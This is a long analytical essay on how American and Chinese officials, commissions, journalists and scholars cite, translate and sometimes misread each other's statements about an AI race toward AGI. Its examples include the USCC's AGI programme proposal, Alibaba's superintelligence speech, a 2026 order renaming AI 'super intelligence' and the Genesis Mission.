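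Helberg's remark differs from the usual stages of a citation loop because he made his own claim instead of quoting anyone in China. Reuters printed it unchallenged beside news of a long official report, so readers had every reason to think the report supported it. Lovely expected many more people to read the 300-word story than the report, and he was surely right.

### An argument that needs no evidence about China

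Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who first proposed the AGI programme to his colleagues, defended it at a hearing on the report in November 2024, saying that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if the Chinese government got to AGI first (Washington Times, 2024). In February 2025 he told Axios that he had urged the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, said in the same interview that he worried less about regulation than about being "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

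Kuiken was planning for the worst, which is a more defensible position than Helberg's. He described what would happen if China reached AGI first, which doesn't require China to be trying. His warning against waiting for the intelligence agencies suggests that the recommendation did not depend on secret evidence. But his argument does assume that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, and that an American crash programme would not do much to provoke a Chinese one.

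Kuiken addressed the second premise in May 2025, at an event of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. According to The Washington Times (2025), he mentioned people who feared that such a programme would set off something like a nuclear arms race and answered that "there basically is one going on right now in the AI space". He was right if he meant the competition between AI companies, but the Chinese government might still do more in response to an American state programme than it was already doing. If he meant a race between governments to AGI, he was assuming what his critics disputed.

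Members of Congress heard both arguments from the same body within a few months. Someone who accepted Kuiken's reasoning could easily come to believe Helberg's claim, although nothing Kuiken said supports it.

### Alibaba as "China"

In late September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a 23-minute speech in Hangzhou titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". According to ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025), he said that AGI now appeared certain and would be only a beginning, because AI would go on to surpass people. ChinaTalk thought this was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence, and a remarkable departure from the industry's usual caution.

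On 4 October, NBC News reported the speech under the headline *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. The headline refers to China, though the speech came from one company, and the opening presents the speech as a sign of a shift in "China's approach to artificial intelligence". The experts NBC interviewed were more careful. Irene Zhang, an editor at ChinaTalk, said Wu's vision of superintelligence was "directly based on Alibaba's business model". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, said that "in reality, they're selling cloud services". Alibaba's shares rose sharply after the speech.

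Helen Toner, the interim director of CSET, said in an interview that some American commentators were wrong to claim that China cared only about applications. She said that some Chinese researchers and "some parts of the Chinese government" had long been interested in AGI and superintelligence, though among companies the interest was mainly at smaller ones such as DeepSeek. Her claim about the government does not rely on Wu. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a website notice about the interview, kept NBC's headline but more exactly described the subject as Alibaba's public embrace of superintelligence.

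NBC reported Wu's speech alongside Senator Ted Cruz's statement that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and a draft Senate bill to help Congress assess whether AI could reach superintelligence. The article quotes no American official who took the speech for state policy, and it doesn't say that Wu prompted the statement or the bill. But a hurried reader could conclude that China had announced a goal and that Congress was responding.

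There are reasons to suspect that a Chinese company speaks for the state, but state funding does not always bring state direction. The Commission's chapter cites an estimate that about 60 percent of financing for science and technology in China comes from government-related sources, once tax incentives and off-budget funds are included. It also refers to "ostensibly private" efforts to build advanced models, which implies that the companies are a front. But Luong (2024), who testified to the Commission as an analyst at CSET, had studied the public-private funds that Beijing uses to steer investment into industries such as AI, and she and her colleagues found that most fell short of their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management. To treat Wu's speech as policy, an analyst would need evidence connecting the two, such as an official plan that repeats his goal or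 a government contract to pursue it.

### From general AI to a "declared intent"

William Hannas, the CSET analyst who thinks the Chinese and English terms for AGI mean the same thing, testified before a House Judiciary subcommittee on 20 September 2023. In *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, Hannas (2023) referred to China's "declared intent to create AGI" and gain a "first mover advantage" over competing nations. He put *tongyong rengong zhineng* in Chinese characters after "AGI" and defined AGI as software that can match or exceed people in all or most fields. He didn't mention there that the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI.

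How alarming the sentence is depends on how the Chinese term is translated. In the looser sense, the sentence would describe almost every country with a technology industry, whereas in Hannas's sense it makes the full claim of an AI race.

"Declared" also implies a declaration, and Hannas cited none for this sentence. The likeliest source of the first half is the Politburo's call five months earlier, but the Politburo asked for attention to the technology's development and did not set a goal of creating it. The phrase "first-mover advantage" appears at the start of the 2017 plan, where it applies to AI as a whole. If Hannas had these texts in mind, he combined phrases from two official documents, issued in different years, into an intention that neither document states.

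Other parts of his testimony contain better evidence. His team had described ten leading Chinese organisations' work on advanced AI, and he counted some 30 laboratories and centres for AI modelled on the brain. He said that Zhu Songchun's institute in Beijing, BIGAI, planned to employ 1,000 people. These are real organisations, and at least Zhu's aims at human-level AI. They support the view that some state-funded parts of China's research system want AGI, but they don't show how much or how soon the leadership wants it.

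Hannas also reported that Zhu regards the pursuit of AGI as equal to China's historic development of nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites. Hannas's note cites a ChinaTalk post about AI proposals at China's annual political meetings in March 2023. Zhu was urging the state to give AGI that status, which suggests that China did not already have a Manhattan Project for AGI.

In the same testimony, Hannas asked Congress for a national centre to collect and analyse open sources on foreign science, arguing that "you can't make good policy if you don't have good data." People who reject his reading of the Chinese term can still agree with that. A member of Congress could have asked a second specialist at such a centre what China had declared.

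### Behind the curtain

Kuiken made his best-known remark at the CNAS event in May 2025. "I think they're doing better than we think they are," he said of the Chinese, "and I assume that their best is behind the curtain." He added that Americans should assume this at all times.

The mildest form of the assumption is sensible, because AI companies everywhere test models before releasing them, so a laboratory's best work is usually not public. But the remark encourages listeners to imagine a secret state programme, which is very different from a company having a better model it hasn't released.

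Evidence also can't change an assumption that holds "at all times". Someone who makes it will take a strong Chinese model as confirmation that China is doing well, and a weak one as proof that a stronger one is hidden. Finding no trace of a secret programme should instead make it seem less likely. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China has a crash programme for AGI, and that such a programme would have a 90 percent chance of leaving no public trace. If she searches and finds no trace, her estimate should fall to about 9 percent. If the programme had only a 50 percent chance of staying hidden, her estimate should fall to about 5 percent. The better China is at keeping secrets, the less a failed search should lower her estimate, but it should never raise it.

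Kuiken's example of a surprise was DeepSeek. It is a fair example of Americans underestimating a Chinese company, a mistake Congress has good reason to allow for. But DeepSeek published R1 for anyone to download, so it doesn't illustrate concealment well.

*Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), the written testimony of Jacob Stokes of CNAS for the Commission's February 2024 hearing, warns at the start that AI is mostly intangible and that its military uses in China are "still shrouded in secrecy". Unlike Kuiken, who later used the secrecy to support a conclusion, Stokes treated it as a reason to be less sure of his conclusions.

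### Two Sputnik moments

In January 2025 the American investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and members of Congress soon repeated the comparison. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, it shocked Americans, who had assumed that they led in technology. That shock helped lead to the creation of NASA and a large increase in spending on science. Anyone who compares a Chinese model to Sputnik is therefore also suggesting how Congress should respond.

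The comparison of R1 to Sputnik captures the surprise well. Miller (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that R1 had sent technology shares falling and set off "a wave of worry". But R1 came from a private company, whereas Sputnik was launched by a government and showed that the government had a space programme. R1 showed that Chinese engineers could come close to the best American models, which matters a great deal for competition, but it was little evidence of what the Chinese state was trying to build.

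Schriver nevertheless told Axios that the timing of R1's release, which he called a "disclosure of Chinese capabilities," was "really quite helpful" while the new administration was considering tighter export controls. He was thus using R1 to support a recommendation that the Commission had published two months before the model's release.

The Commission had already applied the phrase to China. Its 2024 chapter says that "Chinese commentators" saw a "Sputnik moment" in May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player of the board game Go. The State Council released its plan two months later, and American technology and defence circles noticed it immediately, according to Transformer. The chapter's endnote for "Chinese commentators" cites only a 2019 piece by Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, published by the Asia Society, an American organisation.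 Lee knew the Chinese industry well and may have described the mood accurately, but American readers who take the chapter's wording as a report of what people in China were saying are relying on one man's account, written for Americans.

### How hearings frame the question

The title of a congressional hearing is usually chosen before its witnesses, and it can determine what they are asked to explain. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission based its chapter on a 2024 hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*. The agenda lists Helberg as a co-chair and includes a panel called "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum". Because that title assumes China is racing, a witness on the panel could discuss how fast China is moving but would probably find it harder to question whether it is in a race.

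In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Arms Race against the Chinese Communist Party". Its chairman, Brian Mast, called the contest unique because AI helps to improve other AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). This is the main premise of the dominance doctrine, and because it is a claim about technology, no Chinese statement could prove or refute it. Yet in a hearing with that title, it makes every Chinese advance look like a step toward permanent defeat.

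Beall (2025) told a House committee in June 2025 that the United States was in two AI races with China. The first was a familiar kind of rivalry, for commercial dominance and an economic, military and geopolitical edge. The second was toward superintelligence, and he called it unprecedented. The distinction is useful because evidence for the first race, such as a chip factory or a popular Chinese model, doesn't count as evidence for the second. However, Beall asserted both with equal confidence, even though the second needs much more support.

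### Careful American readings

Outside its AGI recommendation, the Commission is often careful with Chinese sources. It attributes boasts about Huawei's chips to Huawei and then gives CSET's finding that the improvement was smaller than advertised. It warns that the 2020 military contracts are a "dated snapshot". A Chinese position paper permits military AI for "legitimate national defense capabilities", and the Commission says that this wording "could suggest" an intention to use AI-enabled weapons. If it had applied the same standard to AGI, it would have said something like China's leaders have called for attention to general AI, but what they mean by it is disputed.

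CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, a 2022 report that Hannas co-wrote, comes close to that tone. It considers whether Chinese research could lead to AGI or superintelligence and neither discounts the possibility "nor treat[s] it as especially probable". It proposes instead that advances may take forms that people don't recognise as intelligence. The report assessed what the research might produce, while his testimony a year later described what China wanted, so the two don't contradict each other. ChatGPT and the Politburo's sentence also appeared in between, and either could reasonably have changed his view. Still, anyone quoting Hannas on Chinese AGI would give quite a different impression depending on which document they used.

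The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2025 also stayed fairly close to the Chinese record. The agencies judged that China "almost certainly" (in American intelligence, a probability of at least 95 percent) had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The date comes from the 2017 plan, which also concerns AI in general. The plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation but doesn't name a country to displace. The agencies added the United States, a modest inference because China could hardly become the leader without overtaking the current one.

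Congress has also heard Helberg's claim contradicted. In April 2026, Chan (2026) testified to the House Select Committee on China that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI".

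## How Chinese analysts and officials use American statements

The fullest study of how Chinese specialists use American statements about AI covers military AI. For *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, researchers at Lancaster University in England searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. They found 140, published between 1988 and 2022, and read all of them, more than 800,000 characters. They also used software to find which words appeared most often and which appeared next to each other. Most of the articles' authors were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics.

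### A benchmark and a model

Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and its name appears more often than the names of all other countries combined. The researchers conclude that Chinese authors measure their own country's progress against the United States and borrow its ideas, policies and even terms. The most common phrases containing its name include "the US publishes" and "the US proposes", so these authors follow American documents as well as American weapons.

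In the oldest article, from 1988, Qian Xiaojiang discussed American decision-support software and told Chinese readers to feel some urgency about it. Few others wrote on the subject until 2015. In late 2014 Chuck Hagel, then the US defence secretary, announced the "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping the American military lead through new technology. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo then beat top Go players, and in 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that the United States was about to make AI a national strategy.

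American success also made these authors anxious. Wang Li, of the China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the United States was trying to widen its lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Hu Xiaofeng, of the Chinese military's National Defence University, co-wrote the most cited of the 140 articles, on AlphaGo. In another article, in 2016, he argued that an army can catch up in mechanisation by buying newer equipment, and more slowly in information technology. With intelligent systems, he wrote, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might not leave enough time. Hu applied the central idea of the dominance doctrine to weapons a decade before Brian Mast presented it at a House hearing.

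Most authors wanted to narrow the gap, which the researchers contrast with American fears of losing the race. A few urged caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that military reforms based on a vague idea of what AI could do would be worse than useless.

The anxiety is probably real, but the sample is likely to exaggerate it. Most people who write articles with "military" and "intelligent" in the title already believe in the subject, and engineers at defence companies gain when the government thinks China is behind. All the articles are openly available, and the researchers warn that they don't represent the military's official position. The collection also ends in 2022 and covers weapons, training and command systems, so it provides little evidence about AGI.

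The researchers are less convincing about what this reading led to. They say that China swiftly emulated the American approach in its 2017 plan, and for the similarities they rely on a *Foreign Policy* article by two American analysts, Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania. Allen and Kania may well be right, but anyone who cited the study as Chinese testimony that Beijing had copied Washington would be relying on an American analysis.

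Chinese authors also make the kind of mistakes that Americans make about China. The researchers quote a typical sentence from a 2020 article by Ji and Zhang that lists the release of the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan among the US military's actions in 2016. The plan was a civilian science document from the White House, but a Chinese reader of the sentence would think the Pentagon had written it.

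### The first line of the Action Plan

The best-known recent American statement of an AI race is the first line of the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance". The next sentence says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces that sentence with annotations. The plan then cites the American victory in the space race. The government's website for the plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, has a gentler version in which victory brings "a new era of human flourishing". These opening sentences don't name China, but Chinese officials would have understood that it was the rival.

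Chinese scholars have paid less attention to the line than one might expect. Xiao Qian, of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, summarised the plan for foreign readers two months later in *Behind America's New AI Policy* (2025). She mentions the title, "Winning the Race", but doesn't quote the plan's first sentence. Most of her article describes deregulation, data centres, energy and chip factories. She attributes the plan mainly to American politics, particularly the "tech right", a movement of conservative investors and entrepreneurs who oppose government interference. She doesn't mention AGI or suggest that China should speed up.

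In Xiao's reading, the administration thinks the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is slow adoption by large, established organisations, so the plan promotes a "try first" culture in industry. The opening line obscures this focus on diffusion, which is also the aim of China's AI+ policy. A Chinese official who read Xiao's summary instead of that line might conclude that the two governments were doing rather similar things.

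She wrongly describes Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, as the administration's own programme and "a large-scale national initiative". Trump announced it at the White House, but the money was to come from OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and other companies. American journalists made a similar mistake when they attributed Alibaba's plans to China. The companies in both cases do have ties to the state, but the wording makes those ties seem closer than the evidence shows.

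There is one account of the first line doing harm in China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the White House released the plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there had said the line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Someone who proposes limits on Chinese AI has to answer colleagues who point out that the Americans have just announced a race for dominance. But the evidence comes from one unnamed participant, quoted by Sacks, an American critic of the race narrative, in an article that also criticises it. The participant was speaking in front of at least one American and may have hoped that the complaint would reach Washington. Sacks did not name a rule that anyone had dropped or delayed because of the American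 announcement. Her account is good evidence that one Chinese advocate of safety felt this way, but showing more would require something like the minutes of a Chinese policy meeting.

The Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, a plan for international rules, three days after the American plan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*. In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, the political scientist Elif Davutoğlu argues that both governments were competing for legitimacy and that the timing was "no coincidence". However, she offers no evidence about the timing, and she calls the Chinese document by the name of a 2023 initiative. The conference in Shanghai takes place every year, so the Chinese government had a reason to publish that week whatever Washington did.

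### A paper and its notes

The most detailed Chinese analysis of Trump's AI policy cited in this report is *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai by Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026). They argue that Obama, Biden and Trump in his first term all treated AI as a technology that the government should promote and, to varying degrees, regulate. In his second term, they say, Trump has treated AI as part of national power and as a way to display his own power.

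Cai and Wang use the Action Plan mainly as evidence about exports. The plan calls for selling complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, and for making American technology the world's "gold standard". Cai and Wang argue that data centres and chips are hard to replace once installed, so customers would come to depend on the United States and lose their say over standards. This is a serious argument that doesn't rely on guesses about American motives. It would apply equally to a country that built its public services on Chinese systems. Cai and Wang don't discuss that case, though they recommend that China cooperate more closely with developing countries on technology and standards.

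Their evidence that AI displays Trump's personal power is weaker. They point out that he revoked Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office, but new presidents routinely cancel their predecessors' orders.

Of Cai and Wang's first 26 notes, 17 cite US government documents, including executive orders, White House reports and a congressional research report on chips. Six cite mainly scholars, and the other three cite the BBC, the American chip industry's trade association and OpenAI. None cites the USCC or RAND, the research organisation whose work has shaped much American thinking about AI and security. Cai and Wang were writing about presidential strategy, so the omission doesn't mean that Chinese analysts ignore either body.

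Cai and Wang went directly to the English originals, which the Commission did not do with Chinese sources in its pages on Chinese AI models. Chinese specialists generally read English, so they depend much less on translators than their American counterparts do. They can still misread a source, as Ji and Zhang's mistake about the White House plan shows.

Cai and Wang cite OpenAI's announcement of Stargate as an example of how Trump gathers computing power, though they acknowledge that companies are the main participants. They use it to argue that the American state and its technology companies are merging their interests, with companies providing the money and the government providing permits, energy and diplomatic help. Another of their examples is Jacob Helberg's appointment as an under secretary of state, which they treat as a sign that the companies have moved into government. Before his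 appointment, Helberg was the commissioner who told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but Cai and Wang don't mention that remark. They call him a former Palantir executive, while Reuters had described him as an adviser to the company.

They take their most dramatic comparison, between the Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project, from another article published at Fudan. They advise China, in more measured terms, to build up its own technology, take a leading part in global AI governance and follow a different path from American "technological hegemonism". They mention general AI only as a risk that people around the world are discussing. They also place both China and the United States in the top tier of AI powers, a more confident judgment than most of the military writers made before 2022.

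### "Super Intelligence" in Chinese

In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump said that American government documents would start calling AI "super intelligence". He also rejected any global mechanism for restricting the technology. China.com's *特朗普要给AI改名为SI 强调美国领先优势* (2026) reported both points, and its headline presented the new name as a way to stress America's lead.

Trump signed the order on 29 September. It covers official letters, public statements, websites and policy papers, but agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to *特朗普签署行政令*, a report for the state broadcaster CCTV (Zhang, 2026). The order's stated reason for the change is that the most advanced systems can now do more than "artificial intelligence" originally described. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that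 Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The existing legal definition of AI applies until there is a new one.

Chinese reporters and commentators translate the new name as *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), often with the English in parentheses. This is the obvious translation, but it is also a usual Chinese term for superintelligence in the older sense. English writers can distinguish the two with a space, since Trump's term is two words and the older one is usually one. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so the terms look identical.

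Xinhua explained the problem the next day in *深读丨美国为何给人工智能改名？* (2026), whose title asks why the United States is renaming AI. The article points out that superintelligence has a strict academic definition that today's large models don't meet, and that no machine had been upgraded overnight. The rest is about how people will feel when machines start to find things out for themselves, and doesn't discuss American power.

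At least one analyst still seems to have been misled by the term. In *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”*, published in the *Greater Bay Area Review*, Mei Yang (2026) acknowledges that the order replaces one name with the other throughout the federal government, but argues that Washington has divided the subject in two. On this reading, "artificial intelligence" means today's industry, which the government wants to accelerate, and "super intelligence" means future dangers, which it can leave to long-term safety policy. The order cannot work like that, because it gives today's industry the new name. Mei appears to have read the academic meaning of *chaoji zhineng* into an American document that uses the words differently. American readers risk making the same mistake if they read an American meaning into *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

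Other commentators treated the name as a political act. Guan Jianbin, who heads an institute within the State Council's Development Research Center, grouped it with the "Gulf of America" and Trump's other new names. Guan's *观察｜从特朗普给AI改名说起* (2026), published by *China Youth Daily*, attributes three motives to Trump: drawing attention away from the risks of AI, seizing the power to define the technology, and getting easy publicity before the midterm elections. Guan doesn't think the renaming will work, because an executive order binds only the American government.

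His first motive has some support, since Trump announced the name in the same speech in which he rejected global restrictions. But *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on the day Trump signed the order. The accord provides for internal controls, outside evaluation and oversight by company boards. The administration would have had little reason to arrange the accord if it only wanted people to forget about risk.

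*改名“超级智能”也绕不开AI治理* (2026), reprinted by China.com.cn, was written by a researcher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology for the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper. It argues that the name "super intelligence" presents a technology still under scrutiny as high ground that America must occupy first, so that anyone who raises a present danger can be accused of slowing the country down. It also treats the term as a way to unite quarrelling companies, and cites the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down as evidence of the quarrel. Companies can easily use the term to show loyalty. For example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, began to call data centres "super intelligence factories".

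The article then describes something very close to a citation loop. In October the United States and 16 other countries signed a statement on science in Kyoto that used the phrase "super intelligence". The researcher predicts that the White House can present such statements as proof that the world accepts the American approach, and the companies' use of the term as proof that the country accepts it too. Each makes the other look more impressive, although both began with one order. This is a fair account of how repetition can be mistaken for agreement, but the researcher doesn't show that the White House has used the Kyoto statement in this way.

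The Chinese government was much more polite. Three days before the order, a foreign ministry spokesperson was asked about the American wording. According to Guancha's *美方使用“超级智能”一词代替“人工智能”，外交部回应* (2026), the ministry replied that China took the American position seriously and respected the American choice of words, and that countries could discuss the matter and seek consensus as the technology developed. Xi had just been to Washington, which may explain the tone. An American writer reporting "China's reaction" could therefore cite either respect or ridicule, expressed within a week of each other. The ministry's answer is the official position, while Guan's article is the opinion of a well-placed researcher. Writers might still be tempted to quote him as the government because his institute is connected to the State Council.

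Counting the websites that carried these articles would overstate how many people wrote them. The *Global Times* piece reappeared on China.com.cn, Mei's article on the portal Sina, and the CCTV report on a site belonging to the *Global Times*. A foreign analyst searching for Chinese views of the order would find each piece several times.

### The race image in English

Chinese state media also discuss the race in English, for readers abroad. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the state-run weekly Beijing Review, is a signed column by Edemilson Paraná rather than an editorial. Paraná quotes OpenAI's statement that AI is a race that the United States "can and must win" to argue that talk of a race helps American companies obtain data centres, energy and light regulation, though he accepts that the rivalry behind it is real. He adds that going faster will look rational to both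 sides if each thinks that any restraint will let the other get ahead.

Paraná calls the result a technological security dilemma. American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance, and its successes then persuade Washington that more restrictions are needed. He blames the interaction rather than either government, but his account starts with an American action. A member of the USCC would probably start with China's 2017 plan.

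The *China Daily* editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (6 August 2026), by contrast, states the newspaper's own position. It begins with the claim, then popular among some American politicians, that Beijing was behind local protests against data centres. It reports that Fox News had apologised on air after a regular guest, the investor Kevin O'Leary, said Chinese money was funding opposition groups in Utah. O'Leary later admitted he had no evidence. The editorial concludes that accusations against China "need not be substantiated to shape public perceptions".

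This is a good example, and *China Daily* then does something similar itself. A new voluntary safety framework for American AI companies would not subject openly published Chinese models to government testing. The editorial calls this an "implicit admission" that the models had become too important to ignore, much as the Commission read a wish for central control into a small chatbot project. The omission could also mean that a voluntary agreement with American companies was a poor way to test Chinese models. *China Daily* objects to the role that Americans give China in the race story, but it also reports with obvious satisfaction that the American lead is narrowing.

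Xiao's later essay, *Beyond the AI Race*, quotes no Americans. It argues that racing language rewards speed over safety and leads officials to see even defensive measures as hostile. She thinks AI makes this worse because a malfunctioning system may look like a deliberate attack and leave little time to find out which it is. She blames neither country and proposes modest steps, such as joint exercises on accidents and a dialogue on terminology. The Super Intelligence order has since made such a dialogue more useful.

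Chinese institutes can sound different when they write for readers at home. In *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a Chinese-language report from Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, Zhu and Su (2023) say that the United States and Europe use "soft rules" for military AI to build their own advantage. At Fudan, Cai and Wang wrote in Chinese about American hegemony in 2026. That same year, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) told English readers that the two leaders had framed AI more pragmatically. These comparisons are loose, since the authors and subjects differ, and writing about a summit is likely to be warmer than a study of export policy. Still, anyone who read only the English texts would underestimate how often Chinese scholars describe American AI policy as a bid for control.

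### Hegemony more often than AGI

In the recent texts, Chinese authors quote American words mostly to show that the United States wants to dominate others, hold China back or protect its companies. They recommend self-reliance and international rules. None of them concludes from an American statement that China must reach AGI first. American reports, by contrast, can cite even a vague Chinese sentence about general AI as a reason to race.

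The American statements explain part of this difference. The Action Plan and the Super Intelligence order are about AI in general, and Trump administration officials have dismissed the idea of a race to AGI. A scholar who writes about the administration's policies therefore finds little about AGI to quote. Chinese responses to the USCC's proposal for an AGI programme would be a fairer test, because that proposal announces a race to AGI.

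The military articles are the clearest exception. Wang and Hu used American plans and achievements as reasons for China to hurry, and Hu thought a country that fell behind might never recover. They were writing about weapons, but their argument could easily be extended to AGI. The colleagues of Sacks's Chinese participant may be another exception, if they did use the Action Plan to argue against safety limits.

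Mei also comes close to describing a race. In early October the Trump administration created a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and reporting directly to the president. Mei compares it to the high-level groups through which Chinese leaders coordinate ministries. The editor's introduction to the article concludes that whichever country first turns its advantage in AI into national strategic capability will hold the initiative. This is certainly a race, but to organise the state well rather than to build a particular machine. Mei's comparison is somewhat ironic because, as the Lancaster researchers note, many Americans have called for a "whole-of-nation" effort in imitation of China.

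Censorship makes the general pattern harder to interpret. A Chinese author can accuse the United States of hegemony without risk, since the government does so regularly, but an article revealing that the leadership had begun a secret race to AGI would never appear. The English-language outlets have another reason to avoid such talk, since their job is to make China look reasonable to foreigners. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry said in May 2026 that the two "leading AI powers" should work together, but a government would say that whether or not it was racing.

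The lack of calls for an AGI race is therefore only weak evidence that China isn't in one. It is still some evidence, because Chinese authors evidently can publish arguments for racing in some form. The censors did not stop military authors from demanding urgent action for years, or Gao Wen and Zhu Songchun from making their own public appeals. If the leadership wanted to mobilise the country for AGI, as it has for self-reliance in chips, more authors would probably be publishing such arguments.

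These analysts' advice to pursue self-reliance could still strengthen the American case for a race. Self-reliance requires state money for chips and data centres, and the USCC has already cited such Chinese spending in a chapter that recommends a race to AGI.

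## Which side responds to which

Journalists often describe a Chinese AI project as a response to an American one, or the reverse, when their only evidence is that one came after the other. Both governments announce so much about AI that nearly every announcement comes a few weeks after something the rival did.

Two recent exchanges are worth checking step by step. The first began with an American science programme in November 2025, and the second with a call to slow AI down in September 2026. They contain three kinds of link. In a documented citation, the later speaker names or quotes the earlier statement, or answers a question about it. In a reporter's inference, a journalist or analyst claims that one event was a response to another, without support from anyone involved. In a coincidence in time, only the dates connect the two events. The later event could still be a response to the earlier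 one, because governments don't always give their reasons.

### The Genesis Mission and China's science network

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Launching the Genesis Mission". It directed the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and decades of government research data in one platform. Scientists would use the platform to train AI models and build agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Officials had 60 days to name 20 challenges for the programme, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to show that it worked.

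These details come from *China launches super-powered AI science system*, an article that Malaysia's *The Star* took from Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*. The article is mainly about a Chinese system launched a month later, which the headline presents as a way "to take on Donald Trump's Genesis Mission".

| Date | What happened | Link to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to April 2024 | China sets up a network of supercomputing centres | None; the Genesis Mission did not exist yet |
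| August 2025 | China's AI+ policy calls for AI to speed up scientific discovery | None stated |
| 24 November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission | Reporter's inference that it answered AI+ |
| 10 December 2025 | A Chinese analyst rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project | Documented citation |
| 23 December 2025 | China launches an AI agent on its network | Reporter's inference that it answered the Genesis Mission |
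| 26 January 2026 | Fudan researchers accept the comparison | Documented citation |

Both inferences in the table come from the same article. According to its headline, China was responding to the United States, but the article later describes the Genesis Mission as "Washington's answer" to AI+. It quotes no official from either country making either connection. It does quote two Chinese scientists who spoke at the launch, but their remarks are about how AI changes research.

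China's network, SCNet, dates from 2023 and opened officially in Tianjin in April 2024, so it can't have been a product of the Genesis Mission or AI+, which both came later. The new part was an AI agent that runs on the network. A scientist describes a problem in ordinary language, and the agent divides it into tasks, allocates computing power, runs simulations and writes a report. The agent supported nearly 100 scientific workflows at its launch, so engineers are unlikely to have built it in the 29 days after Trump's order. Officials had called for this kind of tool in August under AI+ and may have planned the agent as part of that policy, but The Star doesn't report when work on it began. They could still have hurried the launch because of the Genesis Mission, though that would be a response in publicity and much less than a new programme.

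The article also makes China look further ahead than the facts it reports support. A line under the headline describes a network "designed to run without human oversight", while the text says only that the agent doesn't need constant oversight. The article says China deployed its system "at scale" while the Americans were still working toward a deadline, but the thousand or so institutions it cites use the older network, and it calls them "potential" users of the agent.

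An American official seeking money for the Genesis Mission could easily cite that headline. China's supposed response to the programme would then be used as evidence for it. The article doesn't show this happening, as it quotes no American official on the Chinese agent.

### One American comparison, two Chinese readings

Chinese commentary on the Genesis Mission is easier to classify because it names the American order. *America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025) appeared on China-US Focus, an English-language website. Li directs an institute for technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing. According to Li, the American government itself compared the mission to the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project.

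Li thinks the Manhattan Project comparison is wrong and calls it "little more than a political rallying point". The wartime project was secret and had one engineering goal, whereas AI improves through many changes to data, algorithms and computing power, and no country can keep the technology to itself. Li describes the competition as a "protracted war" instead of a sprint. Li also predicts practical trouble for the programme, because Trump had cut federal research funding, the power grid was ageing, and the plan required government agencies, universities and rival companies to share their data.

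Xin, Yao and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) read the same order and reached the opposite judgment in *National Mobilization for the AI Era*. They describe a nationwide mobilisation comparable to Apollo and the Manhattan Project, and take it as a sign of American "urgency". The comparison thus passed from American publicity into a Chinese scholarly assessment, where an American reader might mistake it for independent confirmation.

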